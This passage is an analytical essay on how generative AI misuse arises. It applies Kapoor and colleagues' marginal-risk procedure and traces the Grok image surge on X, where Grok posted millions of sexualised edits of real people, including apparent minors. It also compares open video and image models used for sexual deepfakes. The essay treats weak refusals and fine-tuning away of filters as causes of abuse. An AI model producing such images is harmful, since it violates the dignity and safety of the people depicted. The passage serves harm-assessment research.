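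Their argument about personalisation is more out of date. In 2023 they argued that language models held no direct information about their users, and they set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could befriend people and then mislead them. *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online*, published by the Singapore institute RSIS, points out that AI agents can now retain context and work towards a goal over many stages. It describes a possible next challenge rather than a campaign that has taken place, but such an agent would not need its readers to be looking for misinformation.

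The argument also applies only to abuses that need an audience. A fake nude of a colleague can do harm even if only one person sees it. Simon and colleagues recognise this, and warn that exaggerated fears about misinformation can draw attention away from non-consensual pornography, identity theft and scams.

### Measuring only what a model adds

If people were already committing an abuse, a developer needs to know how much a new model would add to it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives a six-step procedure for assessing this for models with open weights, by comparing them with older technology, such as web search, or with a closed model. The steps are shown here with one of the paper's own examples, digitally altered intimate pictures.

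1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst states who would do what to whom, and with what resources. In this case, individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women with older methods.
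3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social networks can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Users can fine-tune an open model to depict one particular person, and once somebody shares the result, non-experts can use it easily. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. *Ask how easily society can defend itself.* Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall them. Authorities and platforms can still act against the distribution of models tailored to this purpose.
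6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models resist abuse, people will go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable, but they judged it low for automated searches for security flaws in software. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the models too, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

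The finding on intimate pictures is a problem for the demand view. The motive was old and earlier tools existed, yet Kapoor and colleagues found a large added risk using a method designed to discount existing dangers.

The low verdict from 2024 depended on better models not dramatically shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. The Critical cybersecurity rating of OpenAI's Astra makes that doubtful. Astra is a closed model, but open models have not been far behind closed ones, so that low verdict is no longer a safe guide. The verdict on intimate pictures has held up and was, if anything, too narrow, since people used Grok, a company's own product, for the same abuse.

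The procedure has had less influence than it deserved. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Even a good comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune the safeguards away and better reasoning makes misuse more practical. The framework recommends explicit triggers for repeating the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues had themselves noted that their steps cover only known risks and don't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

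### When a lower cost brings in different people

Supporters of the demand view tend to treat the effort that misuse takes as a matter of degree, but that effort can fall so far that people who would not have bothered before now do. Suppose that 100,000 people would like a fake nude of somebody. Making one by hand takes 20 hours, and one person in 100 will do it. If an app then does it in a minute and half of the 100,000 use it, the number of makers rises from 1,000 to 50,000, although nobody's wishes have changed.

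The makers are also different people. The first 1,000 had skill and patience, and many would probably have chosen celebrities, because fakes of celebrities attract an audience large enough to justify 20 hours of work. The newcomers include schoolboys who target classmates. Three of the five parts of the form of misuse (actor, target and scale) have changed, while the motive and the output are nearly the same.

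Some sources for the demand view concede that technology also has an effect. Toyama accepts that guns magnify "latent hurtful intent" that would otherwise be muted or less violent. Baele and Brace expect some AI-written propaganda to come from people who would not otherwise have written any. In *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could further shorten the time between a terrorist's recruitment and action, which has already fallen over the past 25 years.

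Dynamite is a useful precedent. Hammes reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings happened within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. Factories may also have stood near the industrial districts where radical politics flourished, so distance alone is weak evidence that access to dynamite led to bombings. But regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which failed to regulate, they continued until the country dealt with their social causes. Successful bombings also encouraged more people to become anarchists. If the use of a tool can draw people to a cause, demand for the tool is not fixed, and forecasters cannot measure it beforehand.

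A demand theorist can reply that economists use "demand" to mean a schedule of how many people would act at each price, not a fixed quantity, and that the 50,000 makers of fake nudes were on that schedule all along. This is fair, but it concedes much of the argument, because a forecaster who uses the schedule has to study a feature to know how far it lowers the price.

It is more helpful to ask which step of an abuse took the most work. Suppose a propagandist spends five hours writing and 95 hours winning an audience. A model that cuts the writing time by 90% saves 4.5 hours out of 100. Someone making a fake nude by hand might spend nine hours on the picture and one hour finding the photograph and sending the result, so the same cut saves 8.1 hours out of ten. The demand view should therefore work well for propaganda, where attention is scarce, and for biological weapons as long as the main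 obstacle is the skill needed to produce and use them. It should work poorly where making the output was the hard part and one viewer is enough.

### What would count against the view

If the motive is described loosely enough, no case can refute the demand view. People have always wanted to humiliate one another, for example, so any humiliation can be traced to an old demand. A fair test requires a forecaster to write down the existing practice before a model appears, including who does it, to whom and through which channel, and then to check which of these changed.

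The view would be wrong about actors and targets if most users of a new tool had never attempted or looked for the abuse before, and their victims were of a kind that earlier abusers rarely chose. A lasting fall in abuse after a company withdrew a popular tool would also count against it, because people with a firm motive should move to the next cheapest tool. Europe's experience with dynamite is already some evidence of this kind. For misinformation, a sharp rise in reading among people who had previously read almost none would count against the view.

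Individual cases can be hard to classify even when the facts are public. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow, and a court later convicted him of treason. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. The case fits the demand view if he would have gone to Windsor without those conversations, and counts against it if they turned a fantasy into a plan.

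## Does adding an image editor change the form misuse takes?

In the last days of 2025, X gave its users an easy way to alter one another's photographs with xAI's Grok. Within two weeks, Grok had posted millions of sexualised pictures of people on X. Several groups counted the pictures and journalists recorded most of the dates, so the episode is the best available test of whether a new feature changes the form of misuse or only makes an old abuse easier.

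### Fake nudes before Grok

Apps that undress people in photographs were already an established business. DeepNude had become notorious in 2019, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that later nudification apps gain users by advertising on large social networks. It cites the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that found 55 such apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's in 2026. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage.

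Users promoted the apps too. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) covers six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI images, where 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned at least one commercial nudification app. Many of them also shared referral codes. These figures don't measure how many images people made.

X had a problem with non-consensual sexual images before people used Grok to make them. *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (404 Media, 2026) places the Grok images in a years-long history of abuse on the platform. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* likewise argues that the problem of non-consensual AI images on X extends well beyond Grok, and quotes a post inviting readers to see a neighbour without clothes.

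Until then, however, making and spreading a fake nude took several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private, and posting it somewhere else. A would-be abuser might give up at any step. On X, the photograph was already there, and Grok could alter it and publish the result in a single reply.

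### How the editor reached X's users

Grok could edit other people's pictures long before December. According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025), a post on a developer's blog, X's mobile app offered this by April 2025. Users had to press and hold an image to find the option, so it was easy to miss, which is close to what Gaver called a hidden affordance.

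In May 2025 a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat noticed people replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women. Newcombe reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok refused full nudity but posted pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis in the same thread. Dozens of users seemed to be doing this, and the practice appears to have caught on first in Kenya. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reports that Grok began refusing such requests after 404 Media covered the practice.

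By mid-December the requests were working again, though it isn't clear when or why the refusals had stopped. Journalists at The Quint searched X and traced the first recent success to 17 December. They found more requests from 27 December and hundreds by 30 December.

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the editor's launch to 29 December, two days before the surge. But PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reproduces users' complaints from 24 December and a demonstration that Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted on 25 December. On X's website, an "Edit Image" button appeared whenever a user moved the mouse over a picture, and the person who had posted the picture got no notice and could not opt out. The button had therefore been live for about a week when Musk gave the practice its biggest publicity.

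On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. He first commented on the abuse on 2 January, with a laughing emoji, according to the timeline in Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026).

### Counting the pictures

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. That is a fourteenfold rise, from about 35,000 images a day to 490,000. The New York Times reporters based these counts on data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They then used one AI model to pick out images containing women and another to pick out sexual images among 525,000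 images from 1 to 7 January, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With an AI tool's help, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It also identified 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children. The scaled-up totals in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* imply a full count of about 4,621,000, so the estimate for children is

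$$\frac{101}{20{,}000}\times 4{,}621{,}000 \approx 23{,}300 .$$

The count of 101 such images would vary from one random sample to another. For a rare kind of picture, the count typically varies by about its square root, which here is about 10. A 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the sample is consistent with 81 to 121 images, or about 19,000 to 28,000 across X. The same calculation for all sexualised images gives 2.97 to 3.03 million, a proportionally much narrower range.

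Those margins cover only sampling error. If the tool had wrongly flagged one in ten of the 12,995 images, the total would fall by 300,000, ten times the sampling error. Age is especially hard to judge from a picture. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined another 20,000 Grok images, from 25 December to 1 January, and found 30 of girls or very young women in minimal clothing. The earlier dates and a different definition may explain much of the gap between 30 and 101, but the figure of 23,000 children is still rough.

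CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly, to include images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), so Musk's joke picture of himself would count. CCDH didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell edited photographs from invented people or know whether anyone had consented.

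Most of the gap between 41% and 65% exists because the Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted other people. The Independent gives CCDH's figure for women as almost two million, or about 43% of all the images, which is close to the Times's 41%.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with a daily average of 273,000 from CCDH's total. TechSpot (2026) reports Oh's estimate that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

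| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | 65% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| Oh | 5–6 January | One day's output | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations | About 3% fulfilled a request to sexualise a real person |

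Only Fontana and colleagues looked for consent, and they had to infer it from wording. Of the 1,526 requests they confirmed, 57 came from users who wrote as though they were the person in the picture. In late December, Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster, although those replies included ordinary questions as well as requests for pictures. Most of the sexualised images in the surge probably showed someone other than the requester, but nobody has measured the share.

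### The feature or its promotion

The surge has at least five possible causes: Grok's ability to edit photographs, the new button, Musk's promotion, the public replies, and weak refusals. They overlapped in December, so comparing that month with earlier ones is the best way to separate their effects.

Image editing cannot explain the timing, because Grok had already been able to alter other people's pictures for about eight months. In May it also published the results in public threads and granted plain requests, yet reporters saw only dozens of users. Editing, public replies and weak refusals together were therefore not enough to cause widespread misuse. The comparison is weakened by the lack of a systematic count of requests in May, and by the possibility that Grok had become better at editing by December.

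The button was new to the website, but its direct contribution to the counts is doubtful. The counts cover images that Grok's own account posted, which users usually got by mentioning Grok in a reply, whereas the button opens a text box. The button may have mattered mainly because it showed millions of people that Grok could alter any photograph on the site, which would make it a change in what Norman called perceived affordances.

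Output was already rising before Musk's posts, although they coincide with the biggest jump and Conger and colleagues write that interest exploded that day. CCDH's count starts two days before the Times's and is only about 200,000 higher, so Grok was probably producing around 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December. Subtracting those two days' images from the 311,762 leaves about 16,000 a day for the week before. These estimates are crude, because both totals are rounded and the two groups may have collected their data differently, but they suggest that output rose about sixfold before Musk's posts and about fivefold afterwards. He may well have been joining a joke that was already going round.

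His posts could still have made the growth much larger. In Davis's terms, he was lending the practice legitimacy as the site's owner. Putting people in bikinis became a public joke, and some users asked for pictures of men. A user who would never have looked for a nudification app could treat such a request as part of the fun.

Public replies helped the practice spread because every successful request showed others how to make one. Harrison Dupré describes long threads that became more explicit over time, which is how Gaver's sequential affordances would work in public. The requests also appeared under the target's own post, where her followers could see them and add more.

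Most likely, weak refusals made the surge possible, public replies prompted more requests, and Musk's posts made the surge much larger. Grok's public account could not have posted 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women if it had refused most such requests, as it apparently did after the report in May. The evidence that the button contributed is weaker than the evidence for these other causes.

X could settle much of this from its own records. It knows whether each request came through the button or a reply, and could check whether people who saw Musk's posts were more likely to make a request. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data in late 2025 under the EU's rules on researcher access, but X refused.

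### The same function at OpenAI and Google

ChatGPT had been able to alter supplied photographs since March 2025, with the filters OpenAI describes in its system cards. Google let users edit pictures in Google Photos by typing a request from September 2025, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026). If the ability to edit a supplied photograph determined the form of misuse, these products should have led to much the same abuse.

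No comparable public flood of images appears to have come from either company. A Washington Post article carried by The Spokesman-Review describes both companies' rules as relatively strict and contrasts them with X's willingness to allow "undressed" images. But their products also differ from X's in that their editors work in private and don't post results beneath a stranger's photograph. So a comparison between companies can't separate the effect of refusals from the effect of publicity.

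It also can't show that OpenAI's and Google's editors caused less abuse. Researchers could sample Grok's images because Grok published them, but an abusive edit made in ChatGPT or Google Photos becomes public only if the person who made it posts it. Neither company appears to have published a count of abusive edits. Some abusers do use general tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that people who discuss nudification on the message board 4chan share links to Grok and Meta AI as well as to specialised sites.

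Grok's app is a closer comparison because its refusals were also weak, but it had no public replies. It continued to make sexual content of real people after X restricted the Grok account. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Serious abuse therefore didn't require public replies. The replies probably affected how many people joined in and who saw the results, but nobody outside xAI knows how many images people made in the app.

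### What changed after each restriction

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images. Since X had not yet changed what subscribers could ask for, the drop suggests that many users who made these images for free were unwilling to pay even a small fee to continue. A subscription also ties an account to a payment, which may have put off people who wanted to stay anonymous.

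On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and promised to block such pictures in the app where they were illegal. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The blocks left many existing pictures in place. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, and some images from deleted posts were still available at their direct URLs.

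Fontana and colleagues measured the misuse that remained. They collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them. An AI model screened the 50,041 that were still available and flagged 2,643, of which a human annotator confirmed 1,526. That was 3.05% of those screened, or 2.94% without the 57 requests in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

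The 65% and 3% figures don't show how far abuse fell, because CCDH counted every picture of a person in revealing clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues also have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say how much the rate changed. The evidence that people made fewer images of any kind is stronger. Grok produced an image in only about 2.5% of the conversations they collected, whereas Bouchaud found in late December that at least a quarter of mentions of Grok asked for one. This compares finished images with requests, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real decline.

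A minority of users accounted for most of the remaining abuse. The 1,526 cases involved 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. This fits affordance theory's prediction that obstacles mostly deter casual users, but the evidence is weaker because the concentration of abuse in early January is unknown.

The requests were also hard to catch with a filter for explicit words. Three-quarters combined two or more kinds of change, such as clothing and pose. In 28.4% of cases, users asked for a particular sexualised costume, often by attaching a separate picture of it. A check that considers the picture and request together, like the one OpenAI added to Images 2.5, suits such cases better.

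IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation by the magazine WIRED, published in June, found Grok still hosting sexualised fakes of prominent women. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found. The pictures may have been old, new or both, so the finding is better evidence about removal than about how often people were making them.

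### The lawsuits

xAI has placed the blame on users. In July 2026 it sued a man whom it accused of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated suits against SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns X and xAI. These were the first suits by US states over sexual images made with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. The states allege under consumer protection laws that the company misled the public about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy mode" without proper safeguards. They say this mode can turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image or video. Virginia also alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity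 for more profits" in the abuse, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

The company replied that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent" its safeguards, which it said it had promptly tightened. No court has decided between these accounts. Bouchaud's evidence counts against the company's version for late December, because Grok granted plainly worded requests to sexualise teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves. But evidence that the safeguards were weak does not establish the much more serious allegation that the company weakened them to make money.

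Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes an Irish investigation into whether the system had enough safeguards to prevent foreseeable harm. For that question, the pictures from May 2025 may matter more than those from January, because they had shown the company what users would ask for, seven months before it put a button on the website.

### How much of the form the editor predicted

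A forecaster who knew only that a product could edit a supplied photograph would have been right about some aspects of how people misused it and wrong about others.

| Part | Forecast from photo editing alone | What happened on X |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Anyone whose photograph the user can get | Celebrities, online creators and private people, mostly women |
| Actor | Someone who knows the target, as well as strangers | Mostly people replying to somebody else's post |
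| Output | An altered picture of a real person | The same, usually with more revealing clothing |
| Channel | Private messages and group chats, as well as public posts | Public replies, often under the target's own photograph |
| Scale | Many pictures, with few viewers each | Millions of pictures in nine days, visible to anyone |

Photo editing made altered pictures of real people likely, but Grok's users could have put those people in almost any scene. They chose sexual ones because people already wanted such images, as the nudification business had shown, and Grok's refusals were too weak to stop them.

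The forecast was right that ordinary people would be targets. In Bouchaud's sample, only 6% of Grok's images showed a recognisable public figure. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of the targets in their cases as private individuals, 25.1% as content creators and 23.9% as celebrities. In a check, their model assigned these roles correctly only 52% of the time, so the exact shares are not very reliable. About four in five targets were women, which was predictable from the earlier nudification sites, many of which targeted women, but not from the feature itself.

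There is little evidence about who misuses image editors. Bouchaud's estimate that about 83% of the users who asked Grok for images were men is based on the minority whose profiles showed a face or a recognisable first name. Nobody has established how many of the users knew their targets. Some abusers elsewhere had local knowledge. Three Tennessee teenagers say in a lawsuit that abusers made sexual images of one of them from high school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

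Where the images appeared and how many there were depended on how X had built the editor into its site. The same editor in a private app would still have produced fake nudes, and some people would have sent them to the target's friends, but Grok itself posted them publicly. The Times's estimate of 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days exceeds the 43,000 videos that MrDeepFakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes, hosted at its peak. A picture takes much less work than a video, so the ratio exaggerates the difference, but it is still very large.

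This scale is hard to explain on a strict version of the demand view, because the wish to see women undressed did not grow fourteenfold over New Year. However, output fell when X began charging, which supports the reply that Grok had merely lowered the price. Knowing whether the January users had already tried nudification apps would settle the question, but no published study has traced their earlier use.

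Before Christmas 2025, staff at X could have known where Grok's replies would appear and how easily it granted such requests. Knowing this and what the editor could do, and with the pictures from May as a precedent, they could reasonably have forecast large-scale public abuse of ordinary women. The size of the surge would have been much harder to forecast, because it probably depended in part on what Musk posted on New Year's Eve.

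## Do training data, open weights and fine-tuning decide which models are misused?

X could tighten Grok's refusals at any time, but nobody has that control over a model with open weights. People making sexual deepfakes at home can choose among many models and many thousands of adapters, yet a few model families account for most of what they make. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025, revised 2026), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue that developers can foresee which models those will be, because developers' choices about training data, safeguards and release largely decide it.

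Kamachee and colleagues describe the supply chain behind video deepfakes. A developer such as Alibaba or Stability AI trains a video model and publishes its weights. Distribution sites, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face, host the files. Modifiers download them, fine-tune them, and upload the results to the same sites, where others can modify them again. App makers build undressing services on the modified versions, and the finished videos spread through sites such as X and 4chan. People with technical skill can skip the app and run a model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues think safeguards would reach the most people if applied by developers and distribution sites, because there are few of each.

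In their view, a developer foreseeably contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a photorealistic video model without effectively filtering out sexual material, doesn't add adequate safeguards after training, and then publishes the weights. Distribution sites add to the harm if they don't look for and remove models designed for abuse. This is mainly a forecast of which tools abusers will use. It doesn't cover whom they will target and only outlines the channel.

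### Ten video models compared

In October 2025 the researchers listed the general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, which gave ten families. They then examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups to find ones where they could count sexual and ordinary uses separately. Few allowed this, so they settled on six Reddit forums (three sexual and three not), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

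On Reddit, they counted search hits for each model family's name. On Civitai and the archive, they counted the models listed with the sites' sexual-content filter off, then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. They also counted the videos on Civitai made with each family.

Raw counts would mostly measure popularity, so Kamachee and colleagues compared market shares. If $n_m$ is the number of sexual hits for family $m$ and $s_m$ is the number of ordinary hits, the ratio is

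$$r_m=\frac{n_m/\sum_k n_k}{s_m/\sum_k s_k}.$$

Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40.08% of the sexual hits on Reddit and 15.79% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means a model family is more prominent among sexual uses than ordinary ones.

| Family | Share of sexual Reddit hits | Share of ordinary Reddit hits | Ratio, Reddit | Ratio, models | Ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.08% | 15.79% | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
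| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.51% | 23.95% | 1.90 | 0.89 | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.04% | 8.66% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.45% | 10.88% | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| SeedVR2 | 0.00% | 4.66% | 0.00 | 0.82 | – |
| CogVideoX | 0.60% | 7.87% | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2.34% | 7.71% | 0.30 | 0.71 | – |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 4.68% | 10.10% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Cosmos | 0.08% | 6.02% | 0.01 | 0.83 | – |
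| Mochi 1 | 0.23% | 4.37% | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

Kamachee and colleagues name four families as disproportionately sexual in use: Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Only Wan is above 1 on all three measures, and each of the others is above 1 on just one. LTX-Video has the highest ratio of any family for models, at 2.33, but it is almost absent from the sexual Reddit forums and underrepresented among sexual videos, so two of the three measures count against listing it. Perhaps a few enthusiasts made many sexual adapters for it that hardly anyone used.

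Wan's video ratio also could not have exceeded 1.10, even if Wan had made every sexual video, because it made 90.62% of the ordinary ones. Its ratio of 1.04 is therefore weak evidence of a preference, although its 94.08% share of the sexual videos is remarkable in itself. The search terms add noise, since "mochi" is also a rice cake and "cosmos" is an ordinary word. The clearest finding is the concentration on Reddit, where Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together had 86% of the sexual hits and 40% of the ordinary ones.

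All ten families have open weights, so openness cannot explain why people preferred Wan to Cosmos. Differences in safeguards might, but developers disclose little about them. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence about filtering sexual material out of the training data, and CogVideoX's developers said in an email that they had done some filtering. No developer reports a staged release or a test of what its model can do after fine-tuning. Five of the families have licences that forbid non-consensual intimate imagery, including Stable Video Diffusion, the family with the largest number of sexual hits on Reddit.

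The researchers also ran the Reddit search on one closed model, xAI's Grok Imagine, which permits sexual video. It had 0.58 sexual hits for every ordinary one, compared with 1.39 for Wan. Within weeks, Grok pictures flooded X, which showed that closed weights help little when refusals are weak.

### Sexual content as a stand-in for non-consensual content

Kamachee and colleagues study sexual imagery made without consent, but they counted sexual content of every kind. Searching for nonconsensual imagery would have been legally and ethically risky, and the people who make it tend to hide it. The researchers therefore assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for nonconsensual imagery. They acknowledge that some AI pornography is in a cartoon style, but none of the ten video model families seemed to them to be used mainly for that.

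*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) allows a partial check for still images by counting downloadable models of real people. On Civitai, the researchers found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", almost all built to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. Four in five were adapters. One account had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one. The researchers also labelled by hand more than 15,000 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They identified 2,083 that reproduced real people, and 96% of those appeared from their names to depict women.

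Similar shares of Stable Diffusion and Flux models had names advertising sexual uses (3.7% and 4.8%), but 29% of the Flux models reproduced a real person, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion models. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44.3% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were of real people.

The check is imperfect because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what their models were for. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", while 14.5% had the vaguer tag "sexy".

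Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models from eight sites, all advertised for uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About three-quarters offered sexual content and a quarter offered realistic sexual content, but only 935 (4%) offered the likeness of a real person. Civitai's ban on models of real people had been in force for the last year of their data and must have lowered that figure. Even so, most models made for sexual content seem not to target a particular person. Such models are a fair guide to which base models can produce sexual images, but they don't reliably show how much abuse of real people each base model supports.

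### What filtering did to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion offers the best available comparison because Stability AI changed the image model's training data between versions. The company trained versions 1.x, released between August and October 2022, on a weakly filtered collection of web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, it filtered adult content out of the same collection. After users complained, it appears to have trained Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, on such content again, though its report on XL doesn't discuss this.

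Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each version of Stable Diffusion, using three search terms. They got at least 179,345 hits for 1.x, at least 300,000 for XL and 128 for 2.x. They also counted the models that people had built from each version and tagged as sexual, and reported the ratio of these to ordinary models. Dividing the count by the ratio gives the approximate number of ordinary models.

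| Version | Sexual models on Civitai | Ratio of sexual to ordinary models | Ordinary models (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

People built 199 times as many sexual models from 1.x as from 2.x. But they also built about 81 times as many ordinary ones, and filtering pornography does not obviously make a model worse at landscapes. The gap splits into two factors:

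$$\frac{37{,}075}{186}\approx 199\approx 81\times 2.45 .$$

The 199-fold difference combines two factors: version 2.x was 81 times less popular for everything, and its mix of models was 2.45 times less sexual. Attributing the whole difference to filtering would also attribute to it the shortage of non-sexual models, such as those for landscapes.

That might be partly right, however. One Reddit user wrote that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", and others made similar complaints. Hobbyists share tutorials, tools and adapters, and an adapter made for one version generally doesn't work with another, so if the people who wanted sexual images stayed with 1.x, even those who only wanted landscapes had a reason to stay. In that case, filtering caused the unpopularity of 2.x, and 2.45 is too low an estimate of filtering's effect.

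The true effect lies somewhere between those figures, and comparing three versions of one model can't narrow the range much. Version 2.0 also replaced the component that interprets prompts, and users complained that it was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in the community's preferences may have contributed.

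The comparison also can't show that filtering reduced the total amount of sexual imagery, because people who disliked version 2.x could keep using 1.x. Had Stability AI filtered the first version as well, those users would have had nothing to go back to until somebody trained a substitute. A developer that filters later, or alone, may mainly lose users to an unfiltered rival, which seems to be the lesson Stability AI drew.

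Filtering training data may not be enough to prevent misuse. Alibaba reported scoring all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtering it, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. The filter may have been lax, but Alibaba published no details and did not reply when researchers asked. Fine-tuning is another likely reason, because users with enough sexual material can teach a filtered model to generate it and then share the adapter. Some researchers have built image models that resist such retraining, one for up to 2,500 training steps, but this research is at an early stage.

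### Abuse videos and the new open models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) measures abuse more directly than search hits do, because its analysts assess the material itself. They found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The IWF thinks the spread of open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the increase, and its analysts saw offenders adopt the new models immediately. The analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 33% of the AI-generated still images.

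The total number of AI-generated images and videos that the IWF counted rose much less than the number of videos, by 14% to 8,029 in 2025 (*IWF's ‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Still images fell by a third, from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Much of the growth in video may therefore have come from people who had been making still images, and the IWF's analysts had the same impression. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that girls made up 97% of the children in the illegal AI images that the charity assessed in 2025. On this evidence, the new models changed the kind of material people made much more than which children it depicted.

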